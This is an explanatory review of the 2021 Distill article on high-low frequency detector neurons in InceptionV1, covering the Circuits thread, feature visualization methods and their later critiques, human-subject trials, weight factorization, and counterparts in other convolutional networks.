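# Distill's "High-Low Frequency Detectors" (2021) and how the methods of the Circuits thread held up

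## The network, the Circuits thread and the journal Distill

High-low frequency detectors are a family of artificial neurons in an image classifier that respond where fine texture on one side of a small image patch meets smooth or blurry texture on the other. Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah described fifteen of them in the network InceptionV1. Their article, *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, came out on 27 January 2021 in Distill, an online machine learning journal that often used interactive diagrams. It was part of the Circuits thread, a series whose contributors were trying to reverse-engineer InceptionV1 neuron by neuron.

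Schubert and colleagues worried that this approach might work only for neurons that anyone could guess exist, such as curve detectors. Neuroscientists had already found those in animal brains, and it is easy to imagine building one from simpler edge detectors. An approach with that limit would leave researchers stuck wherever a network did something nobody had thought of. The team had not expected high-low frequency detectors, but they could still work out what the neurons respond to, which earlier neurons feed them and how later neurons use their output.

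This argument rests on one example, so it shows that people can understand at least one feature they did not expect, but not how often that happens. A family of neurons that nobody could explain would probably not have got its own article. The feature also seems less surprising once understood. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the thread, that the detectors had confused them at first but seemed "simple and elegant" in retrospect. Schubert and colleagues end by wondering whether the feature is so unnatural after all, since photographers already have a word, bokeh, for the look of an out-of-focus background.

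There are three separate questions here: whether these detectors are real, whether the methods used to find them are reliable, and whether anyone could do the same for a whole network. A good answer to one does not settle the other two.

### What a convolutional network computes

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, takes in the red, green and blue values of an image's pixels and puts out a score for each of about a thousand categories, among them roughly a hundred breeds of dog. It learned to do this from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. Between the pixels and the scores lies a stack of layers. Each layer is a set of neurons, and each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. It multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces the total with zero if the total is negative.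 This cutoff at zero is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. A simple neuron might have only two inputs, the brightness of a left pixel and the brightness of a right pixel, with weights +1 and −1 and no constant. If the left pixel has brightness 0.9 and the right one 0.2, the activation is 0.7. If the two values are swapped, the sum is −0.7, so the activation is 0. This neuron is a crude edge detector that responds only when the left pixel is brighter than the right. When the inputs are themselves neurons, an earlier neuron excites a later one through a positive weight and inhibits it through a negative weight.

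Training sets the weights in a real network, adjusting them in small steps until the scores come out mostly right. The result is a very large table of numbers. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compared these numbers to the assembly instructions in a compiled program, which contain everything the program does but in a form that wasn't written for human readers.

In a convolutional network, a neuron's weights cover only a small window, say 3 by 3 positions. The network applies the same weights, called a filter, at every position of the image, which produces a map of activations, one for each position. A channel is one filter together with its map. The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. The Circuits authors usually mean a whole channel when they write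 "neuron." Counted this way, InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons.

Convolution saves the network from relearning the same filter for every position, but not for every rotation. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) showed that networks learn rotated, rescaled and recolored copies of one pattern, each as a separate neuron. High-low frequency detectors are a family of rotated copies that respond to the same change of texture, each at a different angle.

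The account of these detectors refers repeatedly to four layers of InceptionV1. The network begins with three plain convolutional layers, and the neurons in the second and third, conv2d1 and conv2d2, respond to edges, short lines, simple textures and color contrasts. The fifteen detectors are among the 256 neurons of mixed3a, about a third of the way through the network. The next layer, mixed3b, has 480 neurons, some of which use the detectors' outputs to respond to boundaries between objects. Each "mixed" layer splits into four parallel branches and then joins the results. A neuron's receptive field is the patch of the image that can affect it. Receptive fields are larger in later layers because each layer's window takes in outputs that already cover a window of their own.

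Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness or color varies across an image. In a portrait with a sharp sitter and an out-of-focus wall behind, the hair has high spatial frequency because light and dark alternate every few pixels, while the wall has low spatial frequency because its brightness changes slowly. The change in texture at the outline of the head is a clue that one object has ended there, even if the hair and wall are about the same color. Olah and colleagues interpreted the detectors as one of several heuristics the network uses to find the edges of objects, especially useful when the background is blurred.

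### How to make a feature visualization

A neuron in the middle of a network comes with an index number and no label. The Circuits authors' usual way of giving it a more telling name is to draw a picture, using a method that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, worked out in detail. The recipe starts from an image of random noise. One runs the network on it and reads off the activation of the chosen neuron. Calculus then gives, for every pixel, how much the activation would rise or fall if that pixel changed slightly. One shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

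new image = old image + (small step) × (gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels)

The weights stay fixed throughout and only the image changes. After many steps the noise has turned into something that excites the neuron strongly.

The method works badly in this basic form. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that it produces images full of nonsensical fine-grained patterns that excite the neuron but never occur in photographs. Practitioners therefore constrain the search. They can penalize rapid variation between neighboring pixels, or blur the image at each step. They can also randomly shift, rotate and rescale the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Another option is to train a second model on real images and search only among pictures it can generate, but then practitioners can't tell which parts of the result come from the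 neuron and which from the second model. They can also make the search easier without penalizing anything by representing the image as its component frequencies, scaled to equal energy.

These choices matter especially for neurons that supposedly respond to fine texture. A penalty on high frequencies suppresses noise, but according to the 2017 article it also suppresses legitimate detail such as edges. Someone who reads "fine texture on the left" off a visualization has to trust that the constraints removed the artifacts without altering the texture.

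There is also the danger that one picture shows only one of the things a neuron responds to. To guard against this, the 2017 authors made several images at once and added a diversity term, which rewards the images for differing from one another. For each image they computed a table G that records which channels of a layer are active together:

G(i, j) = sum over all positions of (activation of channel i × activation of channel j)

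Summing over positions discards where things are and keeps something like the overall texture. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between two images' tables, summed over all pairs of images, and the search maximizes it along with the neuron's activation. In one case, a single visualization with eyes and downward curves suggested a neuron for the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse set included images without eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. It even responded to a photograph of a spoon with the right color and grain. Pushing the images to differ can also bring in unrelated details.

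Schubert and colleagues relied heavily on these pictures. They argued that every pixel that differs from the starting noise changed because doing so raised the neuron's activation, and that this establishes a causal link between the pattern and the neuron. Other researchers have since tested that inference.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

The first published description of the detectors was a short example in *Zoom In*, in March 2020. Olah and colleagues wrote that essay to justify a research program and built it around three claims that they called speculative. They modeled these on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, and noted that the last of Schwann's claims turned out to be "horribly wrong."

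They claim that features are the basic units of neural networks and that people can rigorously study and understand them. A feature corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons in one layer. Often a single neuron represents a feature, as with the high-low frequency detectors, but some neurons respond to several unrelated things and so fit this account poorly. Some researchers took it almost for granted that meaningful neurons exist, while others suspected that networks respond mainly to texture and that people had misread the neurons that looked meaningful.

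A circuit is a set of features plus the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues said that these weights make sense too, and that one can read an algorithm off them. They also said that failed predictions would count against them, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. A statement about a circuit is this testable because it covers only a tiny part of what the network does.

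Universality is the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues admitted that their evidence for this was anecdotal. They thought circuits research could survive without universality but would change. If the claim holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it. If it mostly fails, they would have to pick a few important models to study and hope that these stop changing every year.

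The essay lists seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors: feature visualizations, real images that activate the neuron strongly, synthetic images, real images rotated step by step, the weights leading into the neuron, the later neurons that use it, and a replica with every weight set by hand. Olah and colleagues wrote that all seven could be used for high-low frequency detectors with some tweaking. The 2021 article uses most of them, but it rotates synthetic patterns instead of photographs and has no hand-built replica.

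### The thread and its readers

Distill explained on the thread's page that the natural unit for this work seemed to be a short paper on one circuit or one small family of features, an unusual length for a machine learning publication. The journal therefore invited a series of such papers, interspersed with critical commentary from experts in neighboring fields. Contributors organized the work in an open Slack channel, which had more than 600 members by January 2021. Distill tells readers on the page to treat the content as "early stage exploratory research." The thread's previous authors decide on new articles, or an uninvolved editor does if they disagree. This provided little outside check on a paper by the people who had started the thread.

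*Zoom In* opened the series on 10 March 2020. It was followed by a catalog of the neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers, and then by *Curve Detectors* (2020), which describes neurons found in every vision model the researchers had explored in detail. The fourth article, on equivariance, appeared on 8 December 2020 and included the high-low frequency circuit among its examples. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* came seven weeks later and gave a full account of neurons that regular readers had already met several times. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) appeared three days after that and included a replica of the curve circuit, while the high-low article has no replica of its own circuit. *Visualizing Weights* followed on 4 February and used the high-low frequency detectors to demonstrate its techniques.

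The last two articles examined larger structures. On 5 April, Voss and colleagues (2021) described in *Branch Specialization* how related neurons gather in the same branch of a layer. On 8 April, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) described in *Weight Banding* a striped pattern across a network's final convolutional layer, and wrote that one of the major limitations of circuits had been "how small-scale it is."

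*Branch Specialization* ends with an example of the promised commentary, in which Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh, compare the finding with the brain's separate visual pathways and suggest experiments. The high-low frequency article has no such commentary and only thanks three people for comments on a draft. Outside the journal, the newsletter *Dynamically Typed* ran a short, friendly summary. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, covered the article in a review of the whole thread for the *Alignment Newsletter*. Shah found it "mostly interesting as another validation of the tools," because the tools had led researchers to a feature that nobody had hypothesized, whereas one could have predicted curve detectors. Shah also admired how the researchers kept adding evidence after most readers would be convinced. Neither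 newsletter reports repeating any of the measurements, so their approval, though it came from attentive readers, is not a replication.

### Why Distill stopped

On 2 July 2021, five months after the article appeared, *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021) announced a one-year break that "may be extended indefinitely." The editors were volunteers with research jobs, and several had burned out. They had often spent 50 hours or more on the diagrams, prose and structure of early articles. In their 2018 update, the editors had already put the load at 20 to 80 hours per article and complained that they were mentoring authors whom they would later have to accept or reject (Distill, 2018). Help on that scale could amount to co-authorship, which would keep an editor from judging the article independently, and by 2021 the editors had concluded that this conflict came with being a journal.

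Critics also objected that Distill published too many articles by its own editors, which some saw as a kind of corruption. The editors defended these articles as a strength of Distill, but they had held several back to avoid the appearance of corruption. The notice does not mention the Circuits thread when discussing this objection, but the objection is clearly relevant to it because Olah and Cammarata, who wrote "High-Low Frequency Detectors" with three others, were among the four people who drafted the notice for the editorial team.

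The remaining reason was that, after four years, the editors no longer believed in the original plan. The founders had thought that a proper journal would earn academic credit for explanations, visualizations and interactive articles, and that people would then make more of them. The editors now thought that open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones did not change. The effort involved and the need for a rare mix of scientific and design skill held authors back, and a journal could do little about either. The editors now recommended self-publication for most papers.

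These reasons all concern running a journal, and the editors passed no judgment on circuits research. Papers already under review were unaffected, existing threads could still add articles, and the editors might still publish commentary in limited cases. The Circuits thread's page still invites contributions, and the last article it lists is *Weight Banding*, from April 2021.

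## Evidence from images: what the neurons respond to

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues used images to check whether the neurons fit that name before examining the weights. They synthesized images that excite the neurons, found the photographs that most excite one of the neurons, and measured responses to patterns they had drawn. Several later experiments bear on their claim that the synthesized images establish a causal link.

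### Synthetic images

Each detector's feature visualizations show fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. The angle of the dividing line varies from neuron to neuron. Optimizing an image is a good way to form a hypothesis because nobody has to guess in advance what the neuron might respond to.

Schubert and colleagues also used the diversity term to make a batch of images for neuron 136 of mixed3a, looking for other patterns that might excite it. All of the images contained the contrast between fine and smooth texture. The team was "reasonably confident" that any sensitivity to other patterns would have shown up in these images.

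That is reasonable for patterns that excite the neuron about as strongly as the texture contrast does, but less convincing for weaker ones. If neuron 136 also responded at half strength to a patch of plain green, the search would probably never find it, because the texture contrast scores so much higher. The article also shows a diverse batch for only one of the fifteen neurons.

The textured side of the pictures also appears in greens and magentas, though the neurons' name doesn't mention color. Schubert and colleagues bring this up only when discussing the weights, where they suggest that some of the earlier neurons feeding the detectors respond slightly to those colors. The pictures alone don't show how strongly color affects the neuron's response.

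### Photographs that excite the neuron most

To make sure they weren't misreading the synthetic images, the team searched ImageNet's training photographs for the crops that most activate neuron 136. Many show a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, or the rubber dots on the pointing stick of a ThinkPad laptop. Less expected crops show the brushed metal of an MP3 player meeting its shiny screen, and the text of a watermark.

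These odd cases are why the neurons aren't called boundary detectors. A boundary detector should respond where one object ends and another begins, whatever the visual clue. But the neuron fires where the metal meets the screen, which are parts of the same object, and at a watermark, which isn't the edge of anything in the scene. It fires in both places because the texture changes there.

The crops show that a change of frequency can activate the neuron without an object boundary, but they can't show that the neuron stays inactive at a boundary where the texture is the same on both sides, such as a smooth white cup in front of a smooth gray wall. The crops include only the images that activate the neuron most strongly, so an image that leaves it inactive would not appear among them. Someone would have to collect images of such boundaries and measure the neuron's responses.

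Lists of top examples all have this problem. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) mention a similar criticism of synthetic images, that they may miss features that bring a neuron to only 70% of its maximum. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network.) Suppose a neuron's ten highest activations, all above 9, come from photographs of hummingbirds, while a thousand photographs of chain-link fences each produce an activation of 6. The top ten would contain no fences, although fences would account for far more of the neuron's activity than hummingbirds.

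The choice of photographs also matters. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review, describes an experiment on the language model BERT in which people interpreted the same direction in the model's activations very differently depending on which collection of text the top examples came from. The review also warns that top examples often suggest a plausible meaning even for an arbitrarily chosen direction, and that they show only correlation. The hummingbird crop, for instance, contains a sharp subject, a blurred background and an animal's head, and we can't tell from the crop which of them the neuron responds to. The microphone and the MP3 player help because they share the change of texture and little else.

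### Patterns drawn to order

For the third check, the team drew patterns with a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other. They rotated the patterns in steps and varied the ratio between the two frequencies, then plotted each neuron's response against the angle and the ratio. Neuroscientists call such a plot a tuning curve.

Each detector responded only within a limited range of orientations, and together the detectors covered the full 360 degrees. A neuron that responded to any border between two textures would respond twice per rotation, because a plain line looks the same after half a turn. These neurons responded only once, so they distinguish fine texture on the left from fine texture on the right. Varying the frequencies as well showed that the orientation result didn't depend on one particular pair.

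Tuning curves supply much of what the other two checks lack, because they include patterns that excite the neuron weakly or not at all. But the researchers chose what to vary with the hypothesis already in mind. If a neuron also responded to something unrelated, such as a particular shade of green, its curves would look the same, because varying the patterns along either axis wouldn't reveal it. The patterns are also much simpler than fur or feathers. The photographs help here because nobody designed them to fit the hypothesis.

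### What kind of cause a feature visualization shows

"This establishes a causal link!" Schubert and colleagues wrote, on the grounds that every changed pixel is there because it raised the neuron's activation.

Feature visualization gives causal evidence in one sense, because the optimization changes the image and measures how the neuron responds. If the finished image strongly activates neuron 136, then the image caused that activation. Photographs can't give such clean evidence because each one contains many features at once.

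But the statement about every pixel is too strong. The constraints that make the pictures legible also shape them, and so does the diversity term. In the article's diverse batch for neuron 136, for example, extra patterns form along the boundary. Schubert and colleagues discount these as probably outside the neuron's effective receptive field, the area that has a real influence on it. If so, the patterns can't have raised the activation much, and something else must have produced them.

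The bigger gap is between showing that an image drives a neuron and showing what drives that neuron on natural images. A hair dryer held under a fire alarm will set it off, but that doesn't make the alarm a hair-dryer detector or mean that hair dryers set off most alarms. Closing the gap requires knowing that the natural inputs that excite the neuron do so through the same pattern as the synthetic images. For the high-low frequency detectors, the crops and tuning curves make this plausible, which the synthetic images couldn't have done alone.

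### Trials with people

We can also judge a visualization by whether it helps someone predict what a neuron will do. Borowski and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 with groups of 10 and 23 people. Participants saw reference images for a neuron, either feature visualizations or photographs, and then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The group of 10 was right 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

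The researchers intended the photographs as a simple baseline for the synthetic images to beat. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did not do significantly better on neurons hand-picked for clear visualizations than on random ones. The researchers deliberately made the task easy by choosing the two new photographs from opposite ends of the neuron's activation range.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They examined the belief that feature visualizations isolate exactly the features that "cause" a neuron's response, for which they cite the Schubert article and the 2017 article on feature visualization. They reasoned that anyone who understands a cause should be able to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activates a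 neuron and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. Participants had to say which copy still activated the neuron more.

The paper's experiments involved 323 crowdsourced participants, and the occlusion task had 50 in each of five conditions. Accuracy was about 68% with feature visualizations, 66 to 67% with other kinds of reference images, and 60% with no reference images. The visualizations helped a little, but the researchers found no evidence that they gave people special insight into causes. Always picking the copy in which the main object was less covered would have been right about 63% of the time.

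Both trials used the 2017 visualization method. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a better method would help more. Their method, MACO, keeps the amount of each spatial frequency in an image at the average for natural photographs, so the optimizer can change only how the frequencies line up. The team ran a version of the occlusion task on neurons in the output layers of three networks and analyzed answers from 174 people. People did not do significantly better with the older visualizations than with no visualization. With MACO, the odds of a correct answer were roughly two to two and a half times as high as with no visualization.

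The older method's poor result therefore doesn't show that synthetic images in general are unhelpful. Fel and colleagues noted that an informative visualization may sometimes have to depart from the frequencies of natural images, and that realism doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

None of these trials settles whether the high-low frequency detectors are real. The trials averaged over many neurons, and the two mixed3a neurons that Zimmermann and colleagues tested in their main trials, numbers 189 and 227, are not among the detectors that Schubert and colleagues identify by number. The occlusion task would also suit these detectors poorly. The 2021 trial used a covering patch of a single flat color, and placing one over a textured area creates a new border between fine texture and a smooth area, which is what these detectors respond to.

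In the trials, people who looked at feature visualizations were often wrong about what a neuron responds to, including in cases where a few photographs would have led them to the right answer. This is a reason for caution about a visualization that no one has checked.

### Why the extremes are not enough

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network processes feature visualizations in the same way as photographs, without relying on human judgment. They made a visualization for each neuron in InceptionV1's last layer, where each neuron stands for a known category. If the visualization for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

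They measured how similar the activations from visualizations were to those from photographs in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is that between photographs of different categories. The similarity was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations from a synthetic cat were about as similar to those from a real cat as to those from an airplane or a pizza.

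This is a serious problem for visualizations of output neurons. It doesn't directly apply to mixed3a, because Geirhos and colleagues didn't test visualizations of neurons in that layer. Mixed3a is also far fewer layers from the pixels, which probably makes it harder for a synthetic image to activate a neuron there through unusual intermediate processing. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its behavior on ordinary photographs barely changes.

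Their remaining argument is mathematical and applies to any layer. A feature visualization is an attempt to find the input at which a function reaches its maximum, and one can search for the minimum in the same way. Knowing both says very little about the values in between. Take an imaginary neuron that responds to a single quantity s, the strength of the contrast between fine and smooth, which runs from 0 to 1. Two possible response curves are

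A(s) = s

B(s) = s¹⁰

Neurons A and B both have their minimum of 0 at s = 0 and their maximum of 1 at s = 1, so perfect visualizations of the two would be identical. But at s = 0.8, a contrast that a photograph might well contain, A responds at 0.8 and B at about 0.11. At s = 0.5, the values are 0.5 and 0.001. A is a graded detector of texture contrast, while B barely responds unless s is close to 1. A third neuron might reach 0.99 at some intermediate s for another reason, and its visualizations would still look the same.

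Someone who knows only the extremes can guess halfway between them and be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no other method is guaranteed to do better, even if one also knows that the function is a neural network or that it is monotonic, as A and B both are. In these cases there is also no guaranteed way to tell whether a given input brings the neuron closer to its maximum or its minimum.

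This result shows that misleading functions exist, but not how often training produces them. It also doesn't apply to researchers who can measure more than the extremes. Plotting the response at s = 0.5 and s = 0.8 is enough to tell A from B. The frequency-ratio axis of the tuning curves provides measurements of this kind, but the curves cover only two properties of an image, and images can vary in many more.

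Geirhos and colleagues recommended using feature visualization to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining it with other methods such as dataset examples. They added that even this may fail, since people can manipulate dataset examples too. Schubert and colleagues had mostly worked this way three years earlier. In their sentence about the causal link, they claim more than this advice allows, but they had other evidence for their conclusion about the neurons.

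### The state of the question in 2026

Recent work has cast some doubt on the human trials as well as the pictures. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, ran a Borowski-type test on two newer networks but replaced the most strongly activating images with images of intermediate activation that carry almost no information. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but people scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on the other, apparently because the least activating images, which were still shown, let them rule out a wrong answer.

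The 82% and 92% in the original trial may therefore be somewhat inflated, but this probably doesn't explain the advantage of photographs. Borowski and colleagues also tried showing a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, and photographs still did better, by 73% to 65%.

Methods for making the pictures have moved toward natural images. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) adjust an image until the activations it produces in selected layers have the same distribution as those produced by real reference images, instead of maximizing activation. They also fed visualizations of image categories back into the five networks that had produced them. The networks assigned VITAL's images to the intended category 90 to nearly 100% of the time, compared with 16 to 60% for images made with the 2017 approach. In a study with 58 participants, people also found VITAL's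 images easier to interpret.

However, VITAL's reference images for a neuron inside the network are crops that strongly activate it, so its synthetic images already depend on the photographs. Agreement between the two would therefore be weaker evidence than it was for Schubert and colleagues, who could use photographs to check their synthetic images because the two came from separate procedures.

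Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, criticize both of the usual approaches. Maximizing activation can lead to images unlike anything in nature, while collecting photographs above a cutoff tends to yield many that only just cleared it, so that a small change of cutoff can alter what the feature seems to mean. They propose to sample images according to

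q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

Here p(x) is how likely the image x is among natural images, s(x) is how strongly it activates the feature, and β sets how much the activation counts. When β is zero, this gives ordinary images, and strongly activating ones become more common as β grows. There is no cutoff, so an image with a middling activation can still appear. This is a sensible answer to the chain-link fence problem, but Zhou and colleagues tested it on a toy example and DINOv3, a much newer vision model, not on InceptionV1.

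Activation maximization can still recover real selectivity. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies it to a model of brain responses. For a brain area known to respond to faces, repeated runs reliably produced face-like images. However, the run with the highest activation didn't produce the clearest face, and the paper warns against inferring what a brain area "really encodes" from such extreme images.

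Researchers have not agreed on a standard test for any of these methods. Görgün and colleagues wrote that exhaustive benchmarks and clearly defined metrics were still missing, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends treating every description of a neuron as a hypothesis until it has made successful predictions. Colin and colleagues showed people a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active, all together. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but it came last of six models when they had to point to where a feature would appear in a new photograph.

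## Evidence from weights, other networks and mouse neurons

The tuning curves show that each detector prefers one direction, but not why. Every weight in InceptionV1 can be inspected, so Schubert and colleagues looked for the source of the preference in the detectors' connections from the previous layer, conv2d2.

### Where the orientation comes from

"High-Low Frequency Detectors" considers two ways a network could build a high-low frequency detector. Conv2d2 might already contain small neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, which mixed3a then passes on or refines. Late curve detectors form in roughly this way, from smaller, earlier curve detectors at the same angle. Or conv2d2 might contain only neurons that respond to fine texture or to smooth texture, with no preferred direction. A detector would then get its orientation from the layout of its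 weights, because each kind of texture would excite it in one half of its window and inhibit it in the other.

These accounts predict different wiring. If the orientation is already present in conv2d2, detectors with different orientations should take input from different conv2d2 neurons. If it comes from the layout, they should all take input from the same neurons, and only the layout should rotate from one detector to the next.

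The weights supported the layout, since most of the connections into detector 110 come from two groups of neurons. One group excites it on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the opposite. The other detectors show the same split at other angles. The team was surprised to find that the two groups contain the same conv2d2 neurons for every detector. One group appears to respond to fine textures and the other to smooth ones. In their earlier article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues had used this circuit to illustrate what they considered probably the simplest way for a network to produce rotated copies of a neuron.

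### Two factors instead of thousands of weights

To check that the groups were real, and to have a shorter description of them, the team used one-sided non-negative matrix factorization. For detector d, let W(c, p) be the weight from conv2d2 channel c at position p of the window. The method looks for the approximation

W(c, p) ≈ a₁(c) · S₁(p) + a₂(c) · S₂(p), with a₁(c) ≥ 0 and a₂(c) ≥ 0

The channel weights a₁(c) and a₂(c) measure how strongly channel c belongs to each factor, and all the detectors share them. Each detector has its own pair of spatial maps, S₁ and S₂. The method is "one-sided" because only the channel weights have to be non-negative. The maps can have either sign, so they alone determine where a group of channels excites the detector and where it inhibits it.

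Conv2d2 has 192 channels and the detectors' window has 9 positions, so six detectors have 10,368 weights in total. The two factors compress these to 384 channel weights and 108 map values.

A two-factor method returns two factors for any weights, so the team used feature visualization to find out what these two represented. One produced a generic fine texture, and the team named it the HF-factor, for high frequency. The other produced a generic smooth texture and was named the LF-factor, for low frequency. Both factors combine several neurons, with the five largest channel weights running from 0.93 down to 0.55 in the HF-factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the LF-factor.

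Schubert and colleagues tested whether the factors responded to high and low frequencies in general or only to one particular fine pattern and one particular smooth one. They measured the factors' responses to images with a single frequency throughout, at different rotations and at wavelengths from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it. Rotation had little effect on the responses. Averaged over rotations, the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones. This supports the labels, although the article gives no figure for how much of the original weights the two factors fail to reproduce.

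In each detector the two maps are close to mirror images in sign: where the HF-factor excites, the LF-factor inhibits. A toy detector with invented numbers shows why this arrangement works. It looks for fine texture on the left and smooth texture on the right, and all its weights are +1 or −1:

activation = max(0, H_left − H_right − L_left + L_right)

H and L are the responses of the HF-factor and the LF-factor on each side. Suppose fine texture gives H = 0.9 and L = 0.1, and smooth texture gives H = 0.1 and L = 0.9.

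| Illustrative image | H_left | H_right | L_left | L_right | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, smooth right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Fine on both sides | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth left, fine right | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.6 | 0 |

Without the negative weights, the activation would be H_left + L_right, which is 1.8 for the high-low image but still 1.0 for an image that is fine all over. With them, neither the uniform image nor the reversed image produces any activation. The result for the reversed image fits the tuning curves, where each detector responded only once per full turn. The team drew those curves without using the weights, so the agreement supports the account.

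### Reasons for caution about the weights

The architecture of InceptionV1 may make the factors look cleaner than they otherwise would. Between conv2d2 and the detectors, a bottleneck layer reduces the input to far fewer channels before the network applies the 3 by 3 window. The team multiplied the weights on both sides of the bottleneck to get "expanded weights" that connect conv2d2 directly to the detectors. This product is already a sum of channel weights times spatial maps, much like the factorization. Schubert and colleagues noted this, but reported finding similar factors in networks without the bottleneck.

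"High-Low Frequency Detectors" also factorized the connections from conv2d1, one layer further back. To connect layers that aren't adjacent, it linearized the network by removing the cutoffs at zero between them. The paper acknowledges that this is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior," but says it gives a reasonable idea of how one neuron would influence another.

*Visualizing Weights* has an example where linearizing gives the wrong answer. Neuron 345 of mixed3b responds to vertical boundaries, and detectors facing left and detectors facing right both excite it. If we add the outputs of the toy detector and its mirror image, with the cutoffs, a high-low image gives 1.6 + 0 and a reversed image gives 0 + 1.6, so neuron 345 responds to both. Without the cutoffs, each image gives 1.6 − 1.6 = 0. In the expanded weights, fine-texture neurons in conv2d2 therefore appear to hardly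 affect neuron 345, although they actually affect it strongly.

Neuron 181 of conv2d2 fits the account imperfectly. It responds to a contrast between textures, so it has a spatial structure of its own. If detector 70 of mixed3a used that structure, the weights from neuron 181 should form a solid positive stripe down the middle of the window. Instead they resemble the weights from ordinary fine-texture neurons, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. The team guessed that neuron 181 responds more strongly to fine texture, but did not report testing this.

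A more general worry is that researchers who read weights usually start with the largest, and *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that nobody knows how much the many small ones matter.

### What later neurons do with the output

To find out what the detectors are for, Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the combined size of their weights from the detectors (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries of some sort. Others respond to bumps and divots, to shapes like lines and curves, or to textures.

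The boundary neurons often respond regardless of which side has the finer detail. This makes sense because an object can be more or less textured than its background. Neuron 345 combines the high-low frequency detectors with other clues, including edges, color contrasts and the ends of lines. "High-Low Frequency Detectors" gives three more examples of object boundary detectors, neurons 151, 368 and 376. Researchers later split neuron 376 into separate features.

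High-low frequency detectors at some angles excite neuron 314, which responds to double boundaries, while detectors at other angles inhibit it. Schubert and colleagues interpreted the inhibition as a check that the object continues where there might otherwise have been a boundary.

The team inferred all of this from the weights and reported no ablation, an experiment in which researchers set some neurons' activations to zero and observe what changes. An ablation could have shown whether neuron 345 stops responding to blurred backgrounds without the detectors, or whether the network gets worse at recognizing objects. Large weights can't show either effect, because a strong connection from a rarely active neuron may matter less than a weak one from a neuron that is active all the time. The article also doesn't give the share of all 480 mixed3b neurons that take part in boundary detection, so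 it is hard to tell how unusual eight out of 20 is.

### Counterparts in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50, about 29% of the way through each network, and in InceptionV4, at about 33%, the same depth as in InceptionV1. These are individual neurons, not combinations chosen to imitate the originals, and in each network their orientations cover the full circle. The team also factorized the weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, and in each network found one factor for fine texture and one for smooth texture.

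This is better evidence for the universality claim of *Zoom In* than a resemblance between pictures alone, because the construction matches too. But the team searched for matches, and the article gives no criterion for a match and lists no networks where the search failed, so we can't tell how common the detectors are. The agreement in depth is also less precise than it sounds, at least for AlexNet. That network has only eight layers with weights, so moving one layer changes the depth by more than ten percentage points.

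All these networks are convolutional, and they were mostly trained on the same collection of photographs. The team did find three candidate detectors, facing up, down and sideways, in a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scenes. These are suggestive, but that network is also convolutional and trained on photographs.

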